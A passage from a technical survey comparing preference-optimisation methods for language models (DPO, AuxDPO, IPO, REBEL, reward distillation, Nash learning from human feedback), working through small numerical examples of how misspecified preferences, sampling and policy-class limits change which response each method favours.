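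The paper's example has three responses, a1, a2 and a3, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so a2 is best. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities for a1, a2 and a3 are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes it uniform, with an expected reward of 1. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, plus a constant shared by all three. Raising a1's implicit reward above a3's therefore lowers a2's below a3's.

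Suppose the data contain 50 comparisons of a1 with a3 and five of every other pair. Raters prefer a1 to a3, so the many comparisons of that pair push θ up, and DPO converges to θ = 0.40. The probability of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.21, and the expected reward falls to 0.895, below that of the reference policy. If each pair has ten comparisons instead, DPO converges to θ = −0.43 and the expected reward rises to 1.17.

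Setting the derivative of the loss at θ = 0 to zero gives the boundary between the two outcomes. DPO moves in the wrong direction when

n(a1,a3) > 2.00 n(a1,a2) + 1.65 n(a2,a3).

With five comparisons of each of the other pairs, this happens once raters have compared a1 with a3 more than 18 times. If the pairs come from independent draws in which a1 and a3 are equally common, it happens when a2 makes up less than 12% of the draws. So the failure in this example occurs only if the best response is rare among the candidates, and drawing pairs from the uniform reference policy would avoid it.

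Changing β does not help. The loss depends on θ only through βθ, so a larger β moves the policy less but still in the wrong direction. If the reward model in two-stage RLHF can represent the true scores, it learns to score a2 above a1. The policy step then evaluates θ by its effect on the expected reward. Increasing θ from zero shifts probability from a2 to a1 and lowers the expected reward, so RLHF decreases θ instead.

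### The AuxDPO correction

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that adds an auxiliary number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response. Without a constraint, these numbers could explain the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. Near the reference policy, this sum is the effect of δ on the gradient of the expected reward. An auxiliary reward that satisfies the constraint would not change the direction in which RLHF moves the policy. The loss can thus assign to δ the parts of the true score that the policy cannot act on, and the remaining part determines θ.

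In the example, the gradients for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint requires δ(a1) = δ(a2) and leaves δ(a3) free. To reproduce the true scores, βθ + δ(a1) must equal 1 and −βθ + δ(a2) must equal 2. The solution is δ(a1) = δ(a2) = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5 for any pair counts. With β = 1, the expected reward is 1.20.

This is the RLHF solution only in the limit of large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. The DPO parameters reported for the example correspond to β = 1. At that value, the policy in the class that maximises the KL-regularised objective has θ ≈ −1.0 and an expected reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO corrects the direction but moves θ only about half as far.

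The experiments with language models used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. In one setting, the researchers trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and tested on separate benchmarks. The baselines were DPO, IPO and DPOP, a version of DPO that also rewards a high probability for the chosen response. The next table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's generated answers that were correct on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question.

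| Training data | Before | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UltraFeedback** | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| **MMLU-Pro** | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

Ranking accuracy was also measured, by comparing the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses. On RewardBench V2, a benchmark for reward models, training on UltraFeedback raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 14% with DPO and 32% with AuxDPO. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO increased it by 18%. AuxDPO came first in almost every comparison, but IPO did better with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

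These results show that AuxDPO has an advantage over other direct methods, but not that it matches two-stage RLHF, the theory's target, which the tables omit. The large-model experiments also don't follow the theory closely. When a model has many more trainable parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients of the recorded responses are usually linearly independent, so only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly. The large-model implementation replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and prevents δ from shrinking to zero. A further experiment with 20 random seeds fits the theory better, because AuxDPO's advantage was clear when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, where the policy class is most restricted. Full training of the 8-billion-parameter model with AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

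### How the two errors combine

Gopalan and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry preferences, but their projection result extends to any preference matrix with a finite pseudo-true score. Let P̂ be the preference probabilities given by r̂, and let P_π be those given by the implicit reward of a policy π. The loss of π exceeds the loss of r̂ by

Σ w { P log(P̂/P_π) + (1−P) log[(1−P̂)/(1−P_π)] }.

In each term, P is multiplied by the difference in log-odds between P̂ and P_π. This is a difference between the values of one function, r̂ − r_π, at two responses. Since r̂ matches the total wins of every response, replacing P by P̂ leaves the sum unchanged. The excess loss of π over a predictor that knows P is therefore exactly

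Σ w KL(P‖P̂) + Σ w KL(P̂‖P_π).

The first sum comes from preferences that no score can reproduce, and no policy can reduce it. The second comes from restricting the policy class. DPO with a restricted class therefore projects r̂ onto the implicit rewards that the class can express, just as it would if the raters had followed the Bradley–Terry model with score r̂.

Dong and colleagues extend their decomposition into representation loss and aggregation loss to DPO policies that depend on text through fixed features. Their lower bound on DPO's excess loss is mistakenly eight times the mean squared error from responses with the same features, when the inequality behind it supports only a factor of two. If two responses in the even cycle have the same features, the squared error is 1/36 for each pair. The bound would then require an excess loss of at least 0.22 nats per comparison, but π_ref has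 an excess loss of only 0.057.

The three-response example shows how the errors can interact. A is again the short answer, and B and C are the explanations, with the mistake in C. The policy can make explanations more or less likely, but it cannot change the share of them that contain the mistake. The reference policy gives A a probability of 1/3, B 0.30 and C 0.033, while the training pairs come from a dataset in which all three are equally common.

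DPO must give B and C the same implicit reward, so it fits the 60% preference for A. At β = 1, this raises A's probability from 0.33 to 0.43. The excess loss is 0.165 nats per comparison, of which 0.069 comes from the preferences and 0.096 from the policy class.

Two-stage RLHF with an unrestricted reward model instead lowers A's probability to 0.31, although 60% of raters prefer A to either explanation. Nine out of ten explanations are of type B, so the explanations' average pseudo-true score is 0.09 above A's, and the policy step makes them more likely. If the pairs came from the reference policy, C would be too rare to raise B's score above A's, and both methods would make A more likely.

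### Where two-stage RLHF and DPO differ

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF and DPO in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with a true score, that data is unlimited and that optimisation is exact. They measure performance by the true expected reward minus the KL penalty. The result depends on whether the reward model can represent the true score and whether the policy class contains the ideal policy.

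| Reward model | Policy class | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| **sufficient** | sufficient | equal |
| **sufficient** | too small | RLHF, or equal |
| **too small** | sufficient | DPO, or equal |
| **too small** | too small, same implicit rewards | equal |
| **too small** | too small, different implicit rewards | either |

In the fourth row, the reward model can express exactly the scores that are implicit rewards of policies in the class. DPO and RLHF then maximise the same likelihood over the same scores, and the policy class contains the exact optimum for the score that maximises this likelihood. They therefore return the same policy for any preference matrix, whether or not it satisfies the Bradley–Terry assumption. Real systems may not meet the condition on the reward model. Shi and colleagues point to InstructGPT, whose reward model had 6 billion parameters and whose largest policy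 had 175 billion.

The second row changes when the Bradley–Terry model is false. RLHF still finds the policy in the class that maximises the regularised objective for r̂, and DPO may not. But there is no true score to measure performance against, and raters don't necessarily prefer a policy with a higher r̂, as the example with the short answer shows.

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy does not always close the gap between DPO and RLHF. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which only the policy class is too small and RLHF outperforms DPO, even with a sampler designed to make DPO's gradient follow the RLHF objective. When the policy and reward classes are both too small but match, online DPO can outperform both offline DPO and RLHF, because the new comparisons give more weight to responses the policy now produces. With limited data, the methods can differ even if both classes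 are sufficient. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task where the true reward depends on only a few of many features. A separate reward model can exploit this sparsity and needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

### Deterministic labels

DPO and RLHF also stop agreeing when no finite score minimises the loss. Suppose the data contain two responses, y1 and y2, and y1 wins every comparison. The loss is then −log σ(r_π(y1) − r_π(y2)), which keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows. The DPO policy approaches one that always produces y1, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues describe this as the KL regularisation getting weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

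Many preference datasets contain only one judgement for each pair. An unrestricted policy fitted to such data would drive the probability of every recorded loser towards zero relative to its winner. The same can happen when a pair has a few judgements that happen to agree.

β still affects how far the policy has moved at a given stage of training. To reduce the loss on a pair to 0.01, the gap between the implicit rewards must reach 4.6, which means that the ratio π(y1)/π(y2) must grow by a factor of e^(4.6/β). This factor is about 100 for β = 1 and about 10²⁰ for β = 0.1. A developer who stops training early will therefore find the policy closer to the reference if β is large. But the restraint comes from stopping, and it weakens as training continues.

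Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses and one judgement of each pair, in which ya beat yb and yc, and yb beat yc. They trained a policy for 18,000 steps with each of several values of β and repeated every run ten times. DPO always converged to producing only ya, ignoring the reference policy. Reversing the single judgement between ya and yc would have formed a cycle with one win for each response, and the exact DPO solution would have been π_ref for every β.

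The opposite case, a response that never wins, is probably more common. A dataset covers few of the possible responses and includes many of them only once, so some will lose their only comparison. DPO then pushes their probability towards zero based on one judgement, whereas a cautious method would keep it close to the reference model's.

IPO avoids the divergence because its reward is a win rate, which cannot exceed one. If y1 always beats y2, and sampling and the reference policy are both uniform over these two responses, their win rates are 3/4 and 1/4. IPO then gives y1 a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.51 for β = 10, while under DPO the probability of y1 approaches 1 for both values of β.

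Two-stage RLHF has the same divergence in its reward model, but developers usually regularise that model or stop training before it fits every label. Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting makes RLHF more robust in practice. If the fitted scores differ by a finite gap g, the policy step multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e^(g/β), so β again limits how far the policy moves. Limiting the implicit rewards can protect DPO in the same way. Treating each label as 90% certain, for example, reduces the optimal gap for an isolated pair from infinity to log 9 ≈ 2.2.

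## Regression on reward differences: REBEL and related losses

DPO fits differences of log-probability ratios to recorded choices with a logistic loss. Related methods fit the same differences to numerical targets by squared error. The resulting policy depends on the targets, especially on whether they are differences in a single score.

### REBEL's loss and update

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, proposed one such method as a simpler replacement for PPO. REBEL assumes that a score r(y), usually the output of a reward model, is available for any response. Round t starts from a policy π_t. For each prompt, the developer draws one response y from π_t and another, y′, from a base distribution μ, which can be an existing dataset or π_t itself. The next policy, π_{t+1}, minimises

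Σ { β log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − β log[π(y′)/π_t(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)] }²,

where the sum runs over the drawn pairs. The paper writes η for 1/β. The first two terms are a difference of implicit rewards, with π_t in place of π_ref. Human judgements affect the loss only through r.

The loss uses the same algebra as DPO. With π_t as the reference, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective has implicit rewards equal to r up to a constant, which cancels in differences. The squared error measures how far a policy's implicit reward differences are from the differences in r.

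If the fit is exact for every pair, the next policy is that optimum:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is one step of mirror descent, a method in which each step maximises a linear approximation to the objective, minus a divergence from the current point. Here the divergence is KL, and the approximation is exact because the expected score is linear in the policy's probabilities.

Since each round starts from the latest policy, repeated exact rounds with the same score would eventually leave only the highest-scoring response. In their language-model experiments, Gao and colleagues counteract this by subtracting γ log[π_t(y)/π_0(y)] from the reward model's score, where π_0 is the initial policy. Writing u_t(y) for log[π_t(y)/π_0(y)], an exact round gives, up to a constant,

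u_{t+1} = (1 − γ/β) u_t + r/β.

If γ is below 2β, u_t converges to r/γ. This limit is the KL-regularised optimum around π_0 with penalty γ, and β affects only the speed of convergence. In the summarisation experiments β was 1 and γ was 0.05, so each exact round would close 5% of the remaining gap to r/γ.

### Using a fitted reward model as the target

If r is the pseudo-true score r̂, the target r̂(y) − r̂(y′) is a difference of scores even when no score reproduces the raters' preferences, so an unrestricted policy can match it for every pair. One exact round from π_ref gives π_ref·exp(r̂/β), the same policy that DPO finds from the comparisons used to fit r̂. All the misspecification in the policy therefore comes from the reward model. In the three-response example with equally common pairs, the policy favours B over A because r̂ scores B higher. The regression loss is zero, but the reward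 model's excess loss is still 0.069 nats per comparison.

The reward model and the policy can be fitted to different pairs. Raising C's share of the human comparisons from 10% to 50% reverses the order of A and B in r̂, but raising its share of the regression pairs has no effect on an exact fit, as long as the pairs still connect all the responses.

If the fit is not exact, it matters which responses the pairs include. Let Δ(y) be the regression error for one response, β log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] − r(y). With y from π_t and y′ from μ, the mean squared error over pairs is

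(variance of Δ under π_t) + (variance of Δ under μ) + (difference between its two means)².

If the total is small, Δ is nearly constant over the responses that either distribution often produces, and a constant error does not affect the policy. Δ can still be large on responses that both distributions rarely produce.

Gao and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Suppose the mean squared error is at most ε in every round, and let π* be any policy to compare against. With a suitable β, the expected score of at least one of the T policies falls short of π*'s by no more than a constant multiple of √(1/T) + √(Cε), where C is the largest value of π*(y)/μ(y). If π* always gives an answer that μ produces once in a thousand draws, C is 1,000. Drawing y from π_t ensures that the training pairs cover the current policy's responses. The guarantee measures performance by r, so when r is a pseudo-true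 score, it applies to the policy's performance on r̂, which may disagree with the majority.

The regression pairs also matter if the policy class is too small. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses a1, a2 and a3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, while the policy can only express implicit rewards of βθ, −βθ and 0. Minimising the squared error gives

βθ = [n(a1,a3) − 2n(a1,a2) − 2n(a2,a3)] / [n(a1,a3) + 4n(a1,a2) + n(a2,a3)].

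With 50 pairs of a1 and a3 and five of every other pair, βθ is 0.40, the same wrong value that DPO gives. So even a perfect reward model does not help if the developer regresses on these pairs.

REBEL avoids this error in its first round because it draws y from the uniform starting policy. If y′ comes from that policy too, all pairs are equally common and βθ is −0.5, which makes the best response more likely. βθ is negative whatever distribution y′ comes from. This fits Gao and colleagues' more general result that a round of REBEL approximately follows the natural policy gradient, which is the gradient of the expected score, adjusted for how strongly each parameter changes the policy's distribution. If μ differs from π_t, the gradient is averaged over an equal mixture of the two.

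The experiments give some evidence that the size of a score difference carries useful information beyond its sign. Gao and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. REBEL's summaries won 70.2% of the time, PPO's 67.4% and iterative DPO's 63.1%. Iterative DPO used the same reward model, but only to label which of two responses scored higher. Such labels are deterministic, so the DPO loss has no finite minimiser, whereas REBEL's targets are finite. With 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL won 78.1% of the time, but PPO's win rate was reported elsewhere as 77.6%, and the difference is too small to show which is better.

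In another test, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and with one round of REBEL on the same pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate was 44.9% for DPO and 48.3% for REBEL. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended prompts, DPO scored 34.0 and REBEL 34.5. Further rounds of REBEL raised the AlpacaEval win rate slightly but lowered the Arena-Hard score to about 30, and the researchers suspect overfitting caused the drop.

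### Distilling a reward model offline

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the same squared loss without generating text during training. The reference stays at π_ref, the pairs come from a fixed dataset and need no preference labels, and the developer can compute all the rewards in advance. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues prove that minimising this loss over all policies maximises the KL-regularised objective for any finite reward, provided that every pair of possible responses has positive probability.

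They are motivated by how DPO behaves on sparse data. Suppose every response appears in only one comparison. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the losers' probabilities go to zero and the winners keep any positive probability, however small. Almost all the probability can therefore end up on responses outside the dataset. Fitting to a reward model with finite rewards prevents the probability ratio within each pair from diverging.

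The condition on pairs is hard to meet, however, because no dataset contains every possible text. If each response appears in only one pair, the distillation loss also determines only the ratio within each pair, so it can be zero for a policy that almost never produces any of the responses in the data.

Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version, which adds the penalty KL(π_ref‖π). This penalty is large when π gives low probability to responses that π_ref often produces. They derive it by maximising the worst-case improvement over π_ref across a set of plausible reward models. If r_i is one of these models and π_i is its optimal policy, the largest improvement under r_i, after subtracting the objective's KL penalty, is β KL(π_ref‖π_i). They prove that the solution is the π_i for which this value is smallest.

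That selection is correct if the set of reward models contains all weighted averages of its members, but it can fail for a finite list. Suppose one model scores A above B by 1 and another scores B above A by 1. With a uniform reference over A and B, the policy with the best worst case is the reference itself, but neither π_i is uniform. Misspecified preferences can produce this disagreement, since reward models fitted with different shares of C rank A and B differently. In the paper's experiments, distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data, especially in its pessimistic version.

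### Targets that belong to a pair

Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as a special case of distillation in which the winner has a reward of 1 and the loser 0. But a response can win one comparison and lose the next, so its reward depends on the comparison. Their theorem assumes a fixed reward for each response, so it does not apply to IPO. To find what IPO converges to, one has to project a pairwise target onto score differences.

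Let g(y,y′) be a target that changes sign when the responses swap places. Log-odds have this property, and so do win probabilities after subtracting 1/2. With both responses drawn independently from μ, the best scores s minimise

Σ μ(y)μ(y′) [s(y) − s(y′) − g(y,y′)]².

Setting the derivative with respect to s(y) to zero and cancelling μ(y) gives

Σ μ(y′) [s(y) − s(y′) − g(y,y′)] = 0,

where the sum runs over y′. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so one can choose scores whose average under μ is zero. The condition then becomes

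s(y) = Σ μ(y′) g(y,y′) = E[g(y,U)],

where U is an opponent drawn from μ. The score of a response is its average target against such an opponent. The condition resembles win-matching, but it has a closed-form solution because it contains no logistic function.

Wills and colleagues prove this formula for log-odds. Their argument shows that the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every score difference. For any other score t, the loss therefore equals the loss of s plus the mean squared gap between the score differences of t and s. If the policy class is too small, the regression finds the same policy it would find with s(y) − s(y′) as the target.

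The error on any one pair also has a simple form. Substituting the formula for s gives

g(y,z) − [s(y) − s(z)] = E[g(y,z) + g(z,U) + g(U,y)],

which is the average triangle sum of y, z and a random third response. With only three responses, the error on the pair A and B is the triangle sum multiplied by μ(C). In the even cycle with uniform sampling, the log-odds error is log 2 on every pair, equal to the whole preference, so all scores are equal.

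If the target is P(y≻y′) − 1/2, the projection is s(y) = B(y) − 1/2, where B is the μ-weighted Borda score. The policy with this implicit reward is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(B(y)/β).

This is IPO's closed form. Azar and colleagues work in the opposite order, starting with IPO's objective and then looking for a regression loss with the same solution.

IPO can use individual judgements because the minimum of a squared loss depends only on the average target for each pair. A win for y can count as +1/2 and a loss as −1/2, since their average is P(y≻y′) − 1/2. The loss on recorded data is then

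Σ { β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/2 }².

For each comparison, IPO pulls the implicit-reward gap between winner and loser towards 1/2. With the rewards of 1 and 0 that Fisch and colleagues describe, the target would be 1, which is equivalent to running IPO with half the β.

Log-odds regression has no such shortcut, because a single judgement is always a win or a loss and its empirical log-odds are therefore infinite. The developer must first estimate each preference probability, for example with a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the raters' choice.

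### Three fits to the same preferences

When all pairs of A, B and C are equally common, log-odds regression puts B about 0.58 above A, compared with 0.22 for the logistic fit. The following table also gives the resulting policies for a uniform reference and β = 1.

| | B's score minus A's | B's score minus C's | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log-odds regression** | 0.58 | 1.96 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
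| **Logistic fit (DPO)** | 0.22 | 1.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| **Win-probability regression (IPO)** | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

IPO's policy stays much closer to the reference policy than DPO's does, mostly because of a difference in scale. For a win probability p near 1/2, the log-odds are about 4(p − 1/2). With β = 0.25, IPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.39, 0.47 and 0.14, close to those DPO gives with β = 1.

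Log-odds regression favours B more strongly than the logistic fit does because it penalises a given log-odds error equally for every pair. The logistic loss penalises small log-odds errors roughly in proportion to P(1−P), which is 0.24 for a 60% preference and 0.05 for a 95% one. The logistic fit therefore has a large log-odds error on B against C, 1.59, and smaller errors on the other pairs, 0.63 and 0.72. The regression's error is 0.98 on all three pairs. It predicts an 88% preference for B over C, but only a 36% preference for A over B. Its excess logistic loss is 0.085 nats per comparison, compared with 0.069 for the logistic fit.

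Sampling also affects the three methods differently. In log-odds regression, A's score minus B's is 0.405 − 2.944 μ(C), which is zero when C makes up about 14% of the draws. For the logistic fit and IPO, the difference is zero when C makes up 2/9 of the draws, or about 22%. Between these values, log-odds regression ranks B first, while the other two methods rank A first. The table shows this difference for each method. The logistic column assumes that A and B are equally common, but the other columns do not depend on this assumption.

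| Probability of drawing C | Log-odds | Logistic | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **near 0** | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| **0.10** | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| **0.18** | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **1/3** | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| **near 1** | −2.54 | −2.54 | −0.35 |

The first two methods agree at both extremes. At each extreme, some set of scores exactly fits the pairs that matter, so the choice of loss makes no difference.

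For the same reason, the two methods agree under any μ whenever the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

Azar and colleagues place IPO in a family of objectives that maximise the average of Ψ(P(y≻y′)), for some increasing function Ψ, minus the KL penalty. Setting Ψ to the identity gives IPO. Setting it to the log-odds function makes the reward E[f(y,U)], the same score as log-odds regression. They prove that the log-odds objective coincides with DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The two can differ when it does not, as the 0.58 and 0.22 above show.

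This distinction matters for their four-response example, where they attribute DPO's choice of y1 instead of y4 to the 99% preference for y1 over y2. With equal pair weights, log-odds regression puts y4 ahead of y1 by only 0.22. Because a single extreme preference can dominate an average of log-odds, y1 would come first if its preference over y2 exceeded 99.6%. Strengthening that one preference could not put y1 first under DPO's exact solution or IPO, because y1's average win rate would still be lower than y4's.

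### Drawing the two responses from different distributions

The projection formula assumes that both responses come from μ, but REBEL can draw y from the current policy and y′ from another distribution. This doesn't affect an exact fit when the target is a reward difference, but it does change the fit when no set of scores has differences that match the pairwise target.

Suppose y comes from a distribution ν and y′ independently from μ. The pair y and z can be drawn in either order, so its weight is ν(y)μ(z) + ν(z)μ(y), which generally doesn't factor into one term per response. The best scores are then no longer averages over one common set of opponents. A response that comes mainly from ν is scored mainly on its results against responses from μ, and vice versa. Azar and colleagues' proof that their sampled loss has the Borda closed form relies on both responses having the same distribution.

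For example, suppose the policy always produces B, while y′ comes from a dataset that contains A and C in equal numbers. Raters compare B with A and B with C, but never A with C. IPO's loss puts A 0.10 above B and B 0.45 above C. A Borda calculation based on how often each response appears would put B first, because C makes up a quarter of the appearances. When a policy almost always gives one response, every other response's score comes from its comparisons with that one.

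The coding of the labels matters too. One version of IPO's loss uses a label of 1 when y wins and 0 when it loses, which adds 1/2 to the average target. This is harmless if both responses come from μ, because the extra 1/2 cancels. If they come from different distributions, the regression would give higher scores to responses that typically come from ν even if raters were indifferent between all responses, because the average target would be 1/2. Labels of +1/2 and −1/2 remove this bias.

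### Win rates against the current policy

Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to preferences that have no scores, building on earlier work by Swamy and colleagues on self-play. They define a payoff l(y,y′) = 2P(y≻y′) − 1, which runs from −1 for certain defeat to 1 for certain victory. Regressing on l(y,y′) itself would lead back to a projection. They instead draw a third response y″ from π_t and use the target

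l(y,y″) − l(y′,y″).

Both y and y′ are compared with the same response y″, so averaging the difference in their payoffs over y″ gives r_t(y) − r_t(y′), where r_t(y) is the average payoff of y against the current policy. This is a true score difference for any preference matrix, so an unrestricted policy can fit it exactly, even if y and y′ come from different distributions. The triangle condition no longer limits the fit within a round, but the reward changes from one round to the next.

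With individual judgements, let o(y,y″) be 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. The correct target is 2[o(y,y″) − o(y′,y″)]. The paper's formula has o(y,y′) as its first term, apparently by mistake, since the average of the formula as printed is not a score difference. The formula also omits the factor of two, and this omission would have the same effect as doubling β.

An exact round multiplies the policy by exp(r_t/β). In the three-response example with β = 1 and a uniform start, B leads at first because C is still common. C's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.05 in four rounds, and by then A has overtaken B. After about 30 rounds, the policy produces A more than 99% of the time.

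In the even cycle, no single response is a stable favourite. The uniform policy is the minimax winner, meaning no other policy beats it more than half the time. A minimax winner exists for every preference matrix, although it may have to mix several responses. Repeated exact rounds do not converge to the uniform policy. With β = 1, a policy close to uniform circles it about once every 33 rounds, and its distance from uniform grows by about 1.8% per round. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that, however large β is, on-policy sampling is unstable in such a cycle if the latest policy also serves as the reference.

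The convergence guarantee therefore applies to the average of the policies rather than the last one. To use this average, a developer would keep the policies from all T rounds and pick one at random for each response. Suppose the strongest opponent beats the average policy with probability 1/2 + m. Gao and colleagues' bound then implies

m ≤ M√(log K / T) + ½√(10Cε),

where K is the number of possible responses, M limits the size of the fitted rewards after centring, and ε limits the mean squared regression error in every round. β must grow in proportion to √T. With three responses, exact regression and M = 1, 10,000 rounds are enough to ensure that no policy beats the average more than about 51% of the time.

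The coverage requirement is much stronger here than in the version with a fixed reward. The coverage constant C is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all responses and all policies π, because any policy could be the opponent that exposes a weakness. If every policy is allowed, C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response under μ. For text, C is then enormous, so the bound is informative only if the regression error is correspondingly tiny. Gao and colleagues conjecture that allowing general preferences requires this stronger coverage.

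The theorem also assumes a uniform starting policy and no penalty for moving away from it. The proof adapts to another starting policy if log K is replaced by the largest KL divergence of any opponent from that policy. The paper's experiments with language models used reward models as targets, so the reported gains do not show how well the self-play version works.

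## When a majority prefers another response or policy to the optimum

When the penalty for moving away from π_ref is weak, the DPO policy for A, B and C almost always produces B, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. How much this matters depends on which alternatives the policy should be compared with, and on whether majority vote is the right standard.

### Win rates between policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, extend preferences from responses to policies. For one prompt, the win rate of π against π′ is the probability that a rater prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′:

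P(π≻π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y≻y′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. For many prompts, it is the average of these values. Write P(y≻π) for the win rate of a policy that always produces y. Every policy wins half the time against itself, and π′ beats π if P(π′≻π) is above 1/2.

If the opponent can be any policy, we only need to check single responses to find out whether some policy beats π. The win rate of π′ against π is the average of P(y≻π) over the responses that π′ produces, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So if π loses to some policy, it also loses to at least one single response.

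This test is very strict. Always producing a Condorcet winner beats every other policy, because the winner ties with itself and beats every other response. DPO with a finite score gives positive probability to every response that π_ref can produce, so it fails the test even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy for U, V and W loses to "always U" 59% of the time. This defeat is due to the KL penalty rather than misspecification.

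A fairer comparison allows only opponents whose KL divergence from π_ref is no larger than that of π. The policy that always produces U has a divergence of 1.099, while the DPO policy has 0.143. Among policies with a divergence of at most 0.143, the best opponent's win rate exceeds 50% by less than 0.01 percentage points. Gölz and colleagues use the same kind of restriction to define an undefeated policy, keeping both players within a fixed KL distance of π_ref.

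### The verdict on A, B and C

In the population of 55%, 5% and 40% described earlier, A is the first choice of 60% of raters, yet the fit with equally common pairs ranks B first. Since A beats both other responses 60% of the time,

P(A≻π) = 0.5 + 0.1 [1 − π(A)].

With a uniform reference and β = 1, π(A) is 0.39, so always answering A wins about 56% of comparisons against π. As β approaches zero, π(A) also approaches zero, and this win rate rises to 60%.

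With a uniform reference, it is easy to compare policies at equal KL distance because swapping the probabilities of A and B leaves the divergence unchanged. The next table shows how often two opponents beat the DPO policy.

| β | Always A | A and B exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| **0.5** | 56.3% | 51.7% |
| **0.2** | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| **0.1** | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| **near 0** | 60% | 60% |

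At β = 1, the policy with the exchanged probabilities wins by a very small margin, and no other policy within that distance does noticeably better. Most of the 56% therefore comes from the penalty. As β falls, the wrong ranking accounts for a growing share of the defeat, and in the limit for all of it.

### Condorcet consistency

A voting rule is Condorcet consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Liu and colleagues use a population of five people to prove that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example in terms of colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Across all pairs, however, red gets 7 votes, blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so the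 Bradley–Terry fit ranks red first. It predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only 40% do. With a weak enough penalty, the policy always answers red.

Liu and colleagues compare this result with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues propose. NLHF aims to find a policy that no other policy beats. This policy is the minimax winner, which self-play also approaches. Without ties or a KL penalty, it always produces the Condorcet winner if one exists, and otherwise mixes at least three responses, all from the Smith set.

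These statements apply in the limit of a weak penalty. In practice, NLHF also has a penalty, so its policy can lose to a single response outside the permitted distance.

### How large the losing majority can be

The majority against the top-ranked response can be close to unanimous. Suppose there are four responses, A, B, C1 and C2, with these probabilities:

| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
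| **A** | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| **B** | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| **C1** | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **C2** | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A is the Condorcet winner, and there is no majority cycle. Over one comparison of each pair, A wins 0.99 + 0.501 + 0.501 = 1.992 times on average, and B wins 0.01 + 0.999 + 0.999 = 2.008 times. With equal weights, the fit therefore ranks B first. B's fitted score is 0.018 above A's, so the model predicts a nearly even split between them, although raters prefer A to B 99% of the time.

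With a uniform reference, a policy that always answers A beats the DPO policy 69% of the time at β = 1 and 77% at β = 0.1. Because the scores are so close, the DPO policy concentrates on B only when β is far smaller, and A then wins 99% of the time.

A majority this large requires at least two responses besides A and B. With only one, and equal weights, B can rank above a Condorcet winner A only if P(A≻B) is below 0.75, because B's win probabilities sum to at most (1 − P(A≻B)) + 1 and A's sum to at least P(A≻B) + 0.5.

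No population of raters with consistent rankings could produce the four-response matrix. A rater who prefers B to C1 but not A to C1 must rank B above C1 and C1 above A, and therefore prefers B to A. It follows that

P(B≻C1) − P(A≻C1) ≤ P(B≻A).

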